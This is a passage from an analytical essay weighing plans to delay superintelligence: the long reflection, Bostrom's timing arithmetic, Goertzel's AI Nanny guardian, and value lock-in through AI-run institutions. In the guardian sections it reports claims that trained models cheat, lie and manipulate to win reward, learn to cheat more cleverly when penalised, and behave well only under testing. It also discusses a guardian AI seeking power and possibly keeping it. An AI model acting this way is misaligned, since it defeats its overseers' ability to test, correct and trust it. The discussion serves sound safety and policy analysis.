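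### Objections, and a standard of comparison

*How would you build Dath Ilan on Earth*, a LessWrong discussion, includes one fairly concrete plan, in which campaigners would persuade an American state such as Nevada to allow serious prediction markets with large rewards for accuracy. Voters could then look up whether a law was likely to work, politicians would find it harder to bluff, and government would gradually improve.

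Another contributor calls dath ilan a "fantasy setting" and argues that it treats economics as central when economics depends on power. Powerful people could manipulate the markets through subsidies or social pressure, or use them to organise a coup. This is a serious objection to the plan, which assumes that officials who lose from honest forecasts will tolerate them. *Prediction markets are inputs, not the cognition layer* argues that a forecast changes nothing until some legitimate body has to respond to it. The essay also proposes borrowing dath ilan's practice of making "consequence models public", which is nearly the opposite of how the Keepers handle AI.

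Others in the discussion think the people are the problem. One says that dath ilan would need different humans, or a filter to remove the billions least able to cooperate, and doubts that even this would be enough. Another argues that building a stable dath ilan is harder than solving alignment. Both tasks require incentives that reliably produce cooperative agents, but developers control an AI's training much more closely than anyone controls an economy, and other people can interfere with an economy. If so, creating dath ilan in order to solve alignment means starting with the harder problem. But the analogy is rough, and people have at least run fairly cooperative societies before.

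Defenders reply that the setting is a standard of comparison and that these objections mistake it for a plan for Earth. On this reading, Yudkowsky is describing an implausible world that could solve alignment even if alignment is as hard as he fears. I think this reply is largely right about the setting's purpose, but it gives up any claim that the setting shows a guided transition is feasible. The comparison is still useful to planners, because anyone who proposes to guide such a transition with rival states and a suspicious public should be able to say what will replace dath ilan's advantages.

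Yudkowsky himself warns about AI publicly, whereas the Keepers work in secret. TIME (2023) reports that he lost hope of making AI safe in time and decided to tell people not to build it at all, first on a cryptocurrency podcast. Public warnings, unlike secrecy, let rivals see one another's willingness to stop. The long reflection relies on this kind of open restraint, and AI 2040 Plan A relies on open research. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader suggests a conditional pledge, under which each signatory would shut down its AI programmes only if enough other countries and companies did the same. Dath ilan has a single government and doesn't need such a pledge, but rival governments might, and they would need to know who else had signed.

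## The long reflection, a proposal to postpone irreversible choices

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord want humanity to put off the biggest irreversible choices until people have spent a very long time working out what is valuable. MacAskill calls this period the long reflection. It would be something like what dath ilan does in secret, but done openly.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three phases. People first reach existential security, where existential risk (the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) is low and stays low. They then reflect, and take irreversible steps only afterward.

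The reason for reflecting first is that thoughtful people have often been badly wrong about morality. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, opens its interview with MacAskill by citing Kant, an early supporter of universal democracy who also ranked races by moral worth. MacAskill mentions Aristotle's defence of slavery, and thinks we are very likely making equally bad mistakes today. If so, a superintelligence that faithfully served our present values could make those mistakes permanent.

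### How long it would last and what would have to wait

Suggested lengths range from centuries to perhaps a million years. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview in 2018 he suggested perhaps a million years. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he wrote that it would be worth spending "many centuries" reflecting before spreading across the stars. Ord wrote "centuries (or more)" in 2020. In a later reply to Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he said that thousands of years would be ideal, and that after millions of years of delay humanity would start to lose an appreciable share of the future.

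Ord would delay radical steps such as building superintelligence or scattering humanity across the galaxy. *The Precipice* also mentions genetically improving human biology as such a step. Work on narrower and safer tools, such as programs that prove theorems, could continue. MacAskill's book adds the condition that no culture should become powerful enough to conquer the others, which might even require limits on countries' populations. Another is that politicians in particular should not lie to people or brainwash them.

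It wasn't always clear whether the reflection should come before or after superintelligence. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the reflecting society would have "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", which could describe a world that already had superintelligent machines. Ord now says he meant the reflection to come first and thinks MacAskill did too. If so, they are proposing to delay superintelligence for centuries at least.

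### The case for patience

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom concludes that, for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. Each year of delay wastes energy from stars that could have supported an enormous number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it.

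A rough version of the calculation assumes that value builds up evenly over the future's lifetime. A delay is then worthwhile if:

gain in the chance of success / new chance of success > length of delay / lifetime of the future

Suppose the future lasts a billion years and the delay raises the chance of success from 98% to 99%. That is a relative gain of about 1%, so a delay of up to 1% of the future, or ten million years, is worthwhile. If the chance rises from 50% to 51%, the limit is nearly twenty million years. For a delay of three centuries, a relative gain of about one in three million is enough.

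The result depends on counting people who might exist as much as people who do, and on giving the distant future full weight. If value counts for 0.1% less with each year that passes, a one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies only ten to twenty years of delay.

Bostrom's argument shows that a total utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed. This supports a slow, guided transition only if waiting makes things safer. By the same arithmetic, waiting three centuries would be a mistake if it raised existential risk by one in a million. The size of the future doesn't help to determine whether a particular delay would increase safety.

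### If people now alive count most

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what follows if only the interests of existing people count. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that success would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching lengthens the average life as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. So x can be as high as 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

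With the option of waiting, the answer is less reckless. Bostrom's simplest timing model gives:

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers it (a fall of 10% a year makes r about 0.105). The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 now and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a success. The formula gives these waits:

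| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Longest best wait at any steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 4.6 years | 20 years |
| 95% | 15 years | 4.8 years | 32 years |

If safety improves quickly, people soon get most of the benefit of waiting, and if it improves very slowly, they die before waiting has reduced the risk much. Even at a starting risk of 95%, no steady rate of progress justifies waiting half a century.

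Some assumptions favor a longer wait. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the centuries they might gain count for less. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls by only 1% a year, this discounting lengthens the best wait from 31 years to 93. Medicine could also make waiting less harmful to existing people. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, foreseeable within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90% without help from superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then harm them about as much as waiting less than ten does now.

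In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, though it may be one component of a more plausible view. Still, the paper shows how much of the case for a very long delay rests on people who don't yet exist. At today's death rate, about 6.2 billion people would die in a century of waiting. No one knows how many of them a superintelligence would save, but a group that asks for centuries of delay is asking a lot of everyone now alive.

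### Risks that continue during the wait

Wars and pandemics would continue during a long reflection. Ord puts the existential risk for this century at one in six, including the risk from AI. If the risk stayed that high in every century, humanity would have a 58% chance of getting through three centuries and a 16% chance of getting through ten.

This is why Ord puts security first. *What is existential security*, a commentary on his book, describes the goal as a low total risk across all time. The yearly risk has to be about 1 in 95,000 for a 90% chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection, which is roughly 160 times lower than the yearly risk implied by Ord's estimate for this century.

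Background risk limits how long it makes sense to wait, even for people who care about every future generation. Suppose superintelligence has a 90% chance of going well if built today, and war and pandemics carry a combined existential risk of 0.1% a year. After about 105 years, humanity's chance of having survived those risks falls to 90%. Waiting longer would make a good outcome less likely than building it today, even if the extra time made superintelligence perfectly safe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) studies this trade-off and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

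A pause might also leave the world unusually dangerous. Bostrom points out that AI somewhat short of superintelligence could help people make new bioweapons or run swarms of autonomous drones, while a safe superintelligence might help defend against such threats. A society that stops just before superintelligence has to control these weapons without that help. Stopping earlier avoids some of this danger but leaves people with fewer tools for curing diseases or studying alignment.

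### Who would enforce the delay

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that irreversible change is too common for anyone to prevent. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the results are so broad that reversing them would be extremely hard. Preventing this for centuries, he says, would require coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would, enough to deserve the name "world government".

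Ord calls this a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill wants to ban all new technology until the reflection ends. In *The Precipice* he favours only the binding international rules needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone.

This answers the charge that he wants to freeze society, but it also lets ordinary change continue. Over a few centuries, new media, religions or forms of work could settle what people value before the philosophers have made much progress.

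It is also hard to ban superintelligence narrowly. A ship built to settle another star would probably be a huge and visible project, so enforcing a ban might mean watching only a few organisations. But as compute gets cheaper, an AI ban that starts with a handful of data centres might eventually have to cover ordinary computers. Ord's minimum could grow into something close to the regime Hanson describes.

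Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), argues that the phases come in an impossible order. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but people would want to reflect before deciding whether to create such a power. MacAskill's suggestion that the people reflecting might have enhanced intelligence raises the same difficulty, because they would already have decided to change human nature. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that dividing the strategy into two distinct stages may not make sense.

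Ord now concedes that removing every trap first and reflecting second is a simplification. He still thinks the order is roughly right, and compares it to putting out current fires and building good defences before reflecting. Dai doubts that security can come first. He thinks people are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and overconfident about both, so they could make the process go wrong at any point until they have largely corrected these flaws.

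Stocker also thinks the arrangement would collapse. If the first group to explore the galaxy can expect a great reward, a group may prefer breaking the agreement to waiting. Others who expect this have less reason to wait. He concludes that if everyone knew breaking the agreement was selfishly rational, they would also know it could not last.

That is too strong. Stocker's conclusion follows if a group gains by breaking away even when everyone else keeps the agreement. But if inspectors can catch a defector early and the penalty is severe, each group may do better by waiting as long as it expects the others to wait. Like a bank, the agreement could then last a long time but collapse quickly once people doubt it. Stocker expects that preventing defection would take authoritarian institutions, and over thousands of years he may be right.

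He also asks why 500 generations would make sacrifices for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, MacAskill described the long reflection as a time after scarcity, which would make waiting easier. Although people might not much miss a galaxy they had never expected to visit, they would probably want a cure for ageing, so medicine that didn't depend on superintelligence would help sustain the arrangement. But as Stocker notes, greatly extending human life is one of the choices people are supposed to postpone.

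He considers whether much faster reflection could avoid these problems. By one estimate, all the humans who have ever lived have performed around 10^36 mental computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 a second. If philosophy needed only computation, the reflection might take days. But someone would first have to build the computer, which is one of the dangerous steps the reflection is meant to delay.

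### Whether the reflection could end

Hanson also worries that the arrangement could last too long. People who grow up in a static world of debate might come to see it as normal and even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group that liked things as they were could keep everyone else in it forever.

The voting rule strongly affects how long the reflection lasts. Suppose there are twenty major blocs, and in each generation every bloc has an independent 80% chance of wanting to end the reflection. If all twenty have to agree, they do so in about 1.2% of generations, or once every 2,200 years on average. If only fourteen have to agree, there is a 91% chance that the reflection ends in the first generation. Real blocs would influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative. But the lower threshold could leave six blocs in an irreversible future they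 had voted against.

Even without a veto, people might keep delaying and never finish. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water and keeps putting it off. Endless delay is possible even if each person is consistent. If those in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons to wait has replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay in most cases, but he worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing. So a group that keeps out rivals also removes one of the main pressures on it to finish.

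Under Bostrom's 2003 argument, a reflection that never ends loses nearly all the value that was supposed to justify it. A defender could reply that it is still better than extinction or a permanent tyranny, which may be true.

### Whether a slower society would think better

Some critics worry that a long pause would make people worse at reasoning. Wars and markets are often cruel, but they punish groups that misunderstand the world. An engineer learns of a mistake when the bridge falls down, while a philosopher may never discover that a theory is wrong. In a static society without such tests, ideas could spread because they were enjoyable to believe or helped people signal loyalty. And if the economy stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense, so people would have more reason to invent moral arguments that they deserved a larger share.

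Much of this depends on stopping economic growth, which Ord and MacAskill don't ask for. A society without superintelligence could still run businesses, test medicines and build bridges. MacAskill also wants different cultures to try different ways of living, with fairly free migration between them. If people leave one society for another, he takes that as some evidence that the second is better.

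Migration is a useful but incomplete test. A society might be pleasant because it lives off its neighbours. The test also conflicts with MacAskill's suggested limit on population, because the most attractive countries might have to turn people away just when migration was providing the best evidence.

Stocker similarly says that philosophers may do good work because of the pressures around them as well as in spite of them. Thucydides hoped to write something for all time, but he wrote about a war he lived through. Philosophers in the long reflection would also have their own society to defend. If that society depended on something terrible, they might justify it much as Aristotle justified slavery. This is a reason to include many independent societies and not let one small group run the discussion.

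### Whether people would converge

MacAskill hopes that if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with plenty of time would converge on it. Ord is encouraged by about three thousand years of moral progress, which people achieved in difficult conditions and without any formal structure. He argues that if humanity removes the traps and allows enough time, it should reach such a view.

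The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks. We judge past societies by our own values, so whatever changes produced those values will tend to look like progress. Technology may also have caused some of the gains. A commenter on Dai's post argues that machines made slavery less useful to the rich. If that is right, more centuries of thought alone might not produce similar gains.

The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked MacAskill whether a long reflection might undo past moral gains, if those gains were mostly luck. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not generally a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. But he also thought that we have been luckier than average, and that we could have lost feminism, democracy and the abolition of slavery. So those forces may be real but too weak to guarantee a good result.

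There may also be no single answer. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that genuine values can exclude one another. Athens offered broad political participation and Sparta a life of disciplined service, and no society could fully have both. With more time, people might understand that choice better and still not know which way of life to choose.

The order in which people learn things could also matter. Another of Dai's commenters points out that someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy may end up with different values from someone who reads them in the reverse order. The commenter compares reflection to factoring a huge number, where even the best available method can miss the true factors. Someone else replies that a number has the same factors whichever method people use. But if values are whatever a person would endorse after reflecting,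 there is no independent answer to check them against.

A guided transition may not need full convergence. MacAskill also discusses finding a goal that many different value systems would accept. People who disagree about the best society could still agree that a particular machine was too dangerous to build, or that no one should be able to impose a future on everyone else. Such limited agreement seems much easier to reach than a solution to ethics, and people might reach it in decades.

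### The long reflection and the four tests

MacAskill and Ord have thought most about the test of progress. They explain what people should work on, why it matters and what kind of society might do it well, but they haven't given a usable rule for when to stop. Ord wants people to be "sufficiently confident" about their broad aims before they act irreversibly. Different groups will reach that point at different times, if they reach it at all.

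They say very little about exclusion. Ord is wary of setting up a formal structure because it might trap the process, which makes sense for a philosophical debate that nobody needs to run. But stopping a covert project takes inspectors, money and the authority to act, and whoever controls these will guide the arrival of superintelligence, whether or not anyone planned it.

Whether a long reflection could last depends on how long it is meant to be. Some institutions have lasted several centuries, but none has come close to 10,000 years, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. The arrangement's own yearly risk of collapse would also have to be about as low as the yearly risk of catastrophe calculated above.

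Fidelity poses an unusual difficulty here because the long reflection is supposed to change people's values. A founder who returned after a thousand years and found everyone's morals unrecognisable couldn't easily tell whether people had learned something or gone wrong. The group that enforces the delay would have the same problem with its own successors, some of whom might sincerely conclude that they should never give up control.

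## An AI guardian that delays superintelligence

A guardian that never died would have no successors who might abandon its purpose. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed one in a 2011 magazine article, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, and returned to the idea in a 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. His "AI Nanny" is a moderately superhuman AI that watches the whole world and stops anyone from setting off a singularity until people understand how to bring about a good one. It then gives up its role. The journal paper also allows for a version that prevents the singularity permanently.

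Goertzel calls his own proposal odious, in the way that government is odious, and says he would rather have the singularity immediately. He accepts the proposal because he thinks nobody can halt technology, each advance lets less capable people do more damage, and governments are losing the ability to keep watch. He also thinks an AI Nanny would be significantly easier to build than an AI that could reliably produce a good singularity. His last premise is the value judgement that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be bad.

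### The design

The guardian would be only somewhat smarter than people, which Goertzel glosses as perhaps as far above us as we are above apes. It would be connected to worldwide surveillance and would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in people's homes. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve a set of goals that its builders had programmed in advance:

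- It has a strong inhibition against changing these goals.
- It has a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, water and housing.
- It must prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.
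- It has a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- It must be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

The deadline gives the plan a rule for when to stop, which the long reflection lacks. But Goertzel picked 200 years for convenience, and he says he has no idea what happens afterwards. The guardian is instructed to give the world to a smarter AI at the deadline, whether or not anyone knows how to make that AI safe. If the hard problems were still unsolved, people could launch the guardian again for another couple of centuries, but they would have to do so before the handover. If they solved the problems after 20 years, they might have to wait another 180. Goertzel replies that waiting would be no great hardship, because nobody should be dying in the meantime.

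The rule about majorities is weaker than it sounds. It lets the guardian act in secret whenever it predicts that most people wouldn't mind, and doesn't protect a minority that everyone else is happy to mistreat.

The hardest conflict is between keeping the guardian's goals fixed and correcting them. If thoughtful people can easily persuade the guardian that it has misread its goals, sooner or later someone will persuade it to serve their own interests. If they can't, a mistake made at the start will last for 200 years. Goertzel imagines a critic asking what happens if someone notices a fatal flaw just after the launch, and his entire reply is "Oops." He calls the conflict a tough problem without a perfect solution, and concedes that the guardian might also misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded.

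### Objections from rivals, builders and the guardian itself

One of Goertzel's readers objected that someone else would finish a more warlike AI while the guardian was still being built. The objection is serious because the guardian can't keep rivals out until it exists. Goertzel sees two ways to install it. One party could do so without permission, or the most powerful governments could cooperate far more closely than they do today. He thinks such cooperation will get easier once leaders understand the risks. Acting without permission would amount to a coup against the rest of the world, and other states might well go to war to stop it.

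The builders could also add a secret override that makes the guardian obey them alone. Goertzel's first answer is that people who suspected this would probably capture and torture the developers until they gave up the password. That threat might deter developers from cheating, but it might also deter people from taking the job. His better answer is to develop the guardian through an open, international and democratic process. Openness would make a secret override harder to add, but it would also reveal the design to rivals.

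Others worry that the guardian would come to want power for itself. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answers that these arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to an AI competing against rough equals, which his guardian would not have. But the guardian has to remain the most powerful thing on Earth for 200 years to do its job, so its builders have given it a drive for power even if evolution wouldn't. The plan then depends on whether the guardian would give up its power at the end.

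Goertzel also expected advanced AI to have explicit goals that its designers could write down, as in his own research. He admitted that a guardian might be much harder to make if the AI imitated the brain and its designers understood it poorly. Today's leading systems are closer to that harder case, because they are neural networks that learn from huge quantities of data and have no list of goals that anyone can read or edit.

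### What made past regimes unstable

A well-designed guardian would also have to last. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the strongest case that it could. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, by which they mean AI that does every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They don't assume superintelligence. They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would do this.

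They start from the reasons past states have been unstable. Foreigners are the most obvious reason. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before it lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also destabilize a state just by being better off. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

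A world government would have no foreign states to compete with. AI might make one easier to set up, because rival states could agree on a compromise, design AI systems to pursue it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Neither side would then have to trust the other's future leaders. Each would still have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the AI, which is the secret override problem again, but between states.

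Rulers also age and die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg found in an analysis that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Most dictators seem to lose power before they would die of old age. An immortal guardian would therefore remove the danger that comes from aging and death, but that may not be the main danger.

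New technologies and ways of living change values too. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Finnveden and colleagues expect such changes to stop once people have invented every major technology. But a guided transition has to last while people are still inventing them. The guardian could ban inventions that threaten its position, but the research it is supposed to protect may change people's values more than the printing press did.

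Rebellion is the last of the four. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order or join a revolt. If AI systems do all the work that keeps the institution running, it no longer depends on people whose goals differ from its own. This also means that nobody inside a cruel institution could refuse its orders. A dominant institution could make loyal AIs that far outnumber both humans and disloyal AIs, and use them to watch everyone as closely as it needed to. Finnveden and colleagues think it might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle space.

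### How a guardian could keep its goals

People pass on values by teaching their children and writing things down, and something gets lost each time. A digital guardian can keep exact copies of its original goals, or of an entire mind that understands them, and regularly compare the copies.

The simplest way to correct errors is a majority vote among copies. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has an independent one-in-a-million chance, p, of flipping each year, and the guardian resets any copy that disagrees with the majority once a year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 3p², or three in a trillion. A mind stored in a trillion bits would still pick up about three errors a year. Five copies reduce the probability per bit to about 10p³, so the whole mind would pick up about one error every 100,000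 years. With seven copies, it would pick up about one in nearly 30 billion years.

Keeping the copies in many places also protects them from fires, earthquakes and assassins. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all.

But a perfect copy of the goals doesn't guarantee that the guardian keeps acting on them. An AI has to learn to handle new situations, and what it learns may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. For an important decision, the guardian could start up a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgement. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them argue. For routine work, it could frequently reset its AIs to a state it had already tested thoroughly.

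It could also put decisions to a vote among many AIs with slightly different experiences. This works well against random drift. If each of 101 AIs has an independent 5% chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is negligible. But if they all inherited the same flaw from training, they will all vote for the same wrong answer, and the vote will make it look trustworthy.

A very cautious institution could refuse to let its AIs think about anything that might change their values. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions halting progress in philosophy, or even in technology and society as a whole. This would make the institution very stable but useless for a guided transition, since the point of waiting is to learn. A guardian that delays superintelligence to give people time to reflect has to let them change their minds about what is good, while its own view of its job stays fixed. That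 is possible in principle. The paper describes institutions that are stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. But someone has to specify in advance what counts as reflection and what counts as manipulation.

### How confident anyone should be

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and fending off disruption solid. They are less sure that AI systems will reliably pursue the intended goals over long periods. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that anyone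 should give this at least a 20% chance.

Three centuries is a very short time by these standards, so a defender of guided transitions can rely on much weaker claims. The institution wouldn't have to be very stable at first. Its founders might make it secure enough for a few decades and use that time to make it secure for a few hundred years. In the survival formula used earlier, the hazard would then fall over time, which helps the defender's case more than anything else.

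Human institutions have a poor record of lasting for centuries. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), put the typical life of a national constitution since 1789 at about nineteen years. If constitutions failed at a steady rate, that would mean a 4% or 5% risk of failure each year, and less than one chance in ten thousand of lasting three centuries. A 90% chance of lasting that long requires a yearly risk more than a hundred times lower.

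The comparison is a little unfair, because a country may replace its constitution and keep its courts, borders and most of its policies, and the constitution of the United States has been in force since 1789. On the other hand, officials can come to read a surviving text in ways its drafters would have hated, so these figures could understate how often an institution's purpose changes. Either way, a group that wants to guide AI for centuries with ordinary human institutions has to do far better than most founders, so it would understandably want a machine to help.

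Under ordinary institutions, someone else could also build an AI that locks in their values. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, there is a 26% chance that somebody locks in their values during a 300-year wait. A guardian could prevent this, but only by establishing a stable state of its own first.

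### The guardian is close to what it is meant to postpone

People want to delay superintelligence because they don't know how to make it safe. But to delay it for centuries, an AI guardian would have to control the world, defeat everyone who tried to get around it, and keep to its purpose in situations nobody foresaw. If people could trust an AI to do all that, they would already have solved much of the safety problem they wanted time to solve.

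Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made this objection early on. According to GreaterWrong's encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that making the guardian safe requires solving most, if not all, of the problems in making a friendly superintelligence.

The objection applies especially to Goertzel's guardian. An AI as far above us as we are above apes would outperform the best human experts at nearly everything, so it would already count as a superintelligence in the sense used here. Finnveden and colleagues need only AGI of about human level, but their institution would run enough copies to outnumber humanity. A billion loyal AIs with the skills of a good police officer would be about as hard to overthrow as one very clever AI, and disloyal ones would be about as dangerous.

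A good reply is that making the guardian safe requires less than making a full superintelligence safe. Goertzel's version concerns self-improvement. A superintelligence that repeatedly redesigns itself has to keep its goals through every redesign, including those that no human can follow. The guardian stays roughly as its builders made it, so they can study and test the same system that will do the job. He also thinks that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involves irreducible uncertainty, and a smaller gap in intelligence should leave less of it.

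The guardian's purpose can also be narrower. A superintelligence that shapes the whole future needs a good account of what is worth wanting, or at least a good way to find one, whereas a guardian might only need to recognise attempts to build a superintelligence and stop them without doing much other harm. Its mistakes might be less permanent, provided it steps down.

On this view, Goertzel gave his guardian too many duties. An AI that must also abolish disease, death and scarcity needs access to hospitals, farms and laboratories, and can go wrong in far more ways. A guardian that only polices computers would be safer to build, but people would find a 200-year wait much harder to bear without the benefits of those extra duties.

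The disagreement is partly about how much safer the guardian is than the superintelligence it holds back. Let g be the chance that the guardian goes disastrously wrong, s the chance that a superintelligence built now does, and l the chance that one built after the wait does. The guardian improves the odds if (1 − g)(1 − l) is greater than 1 − s, which means:

g < 1 − (1 − s) / (1 − l)

If waiting would cut the risk from superintelligence from 50% to 5%, the guardian is worth building as long as its own risk is below 47%. If waiting would only cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the guardian's own risk has to be below about 5%. If the guardian is as dangerous as the superintelligence, building it can't help, however much people learn during the wait. So the plan looks best to someone who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous today, a limited guardian is much less so, and people will use the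 time well. The calculation leaves out the option of delaying without a guardian, which may be better than either building one or going straight to superintelligence.

Recent evidence doesn't suggest that the guardian's risk would be low. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet. Finnveden and colleagues hoped that developers could test AI systems thoroughly in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones meant to provoke bad behaviour.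 Such testing helps much less if the systems learn to behave well only in tests.

Even so, the plan isn't logically circular, because people could solve enough of alignment to build a limited guardian and use the time it provides to solve the rest. But until the guardian was ready, somebody would have to hold back rivals by ordinary human means, and the builders would face constant pressure to finish before they had tested it properly. An AI guardian might extend a slowdown of ten or twenty years to centuries, but people would have to achieve that initial slowdown without it.

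### The dispute over handoverism

In late 2026, AI company leaders began to argue in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. Goertzel's guardian would be a temporary handover, and AI 2040 Plan A would transfer some state powers to AI in 2040.

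Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the idea in a Harvard lecture in October, speaking for himself. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, his essay based on the lecture, describes how a handover to AI might happen without anyone choosing it. Suppose a company's AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people can. Human managers then only slow the company down, and competition pushes them to let the AI systems run it. If this happens across the economy, people lose control of it. Ball thinks many in the industry quietly accept the end of "human primacy", and he wants them to stop.

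Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he believed a future with more human agency was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying, "I want people to have the agency over the future." She also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety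 are at stake.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post, in which he wrote that people have argued since ancient times that autocrats decide better and faster than democracies. Even if that were true, he wrote, it wouldn't justify giving up self-determination, and the same reasoning "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation is often desirable. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with him.

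Most of the remarks that Mills collected fit his distinction. They concern AI that takes over safety-critical decisions or runs a research group, and a person could want both and still want elected governments. One remark is harder to place because it concerns deciding who gets what, which is a large part of governing. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, though he offered this as one possibility among others and said the rules could derive from human values.

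Critics found his denial unconvincing for different reasons. Williams thinks that Amodei's writing reasonably implies support for handover and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours handover, though this is her guess about a group with no clear membership. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raises the more basic objection that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such machines at all, and that nobody has held a vote on that question. Amodei told CBS in September that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, but that it would take years.

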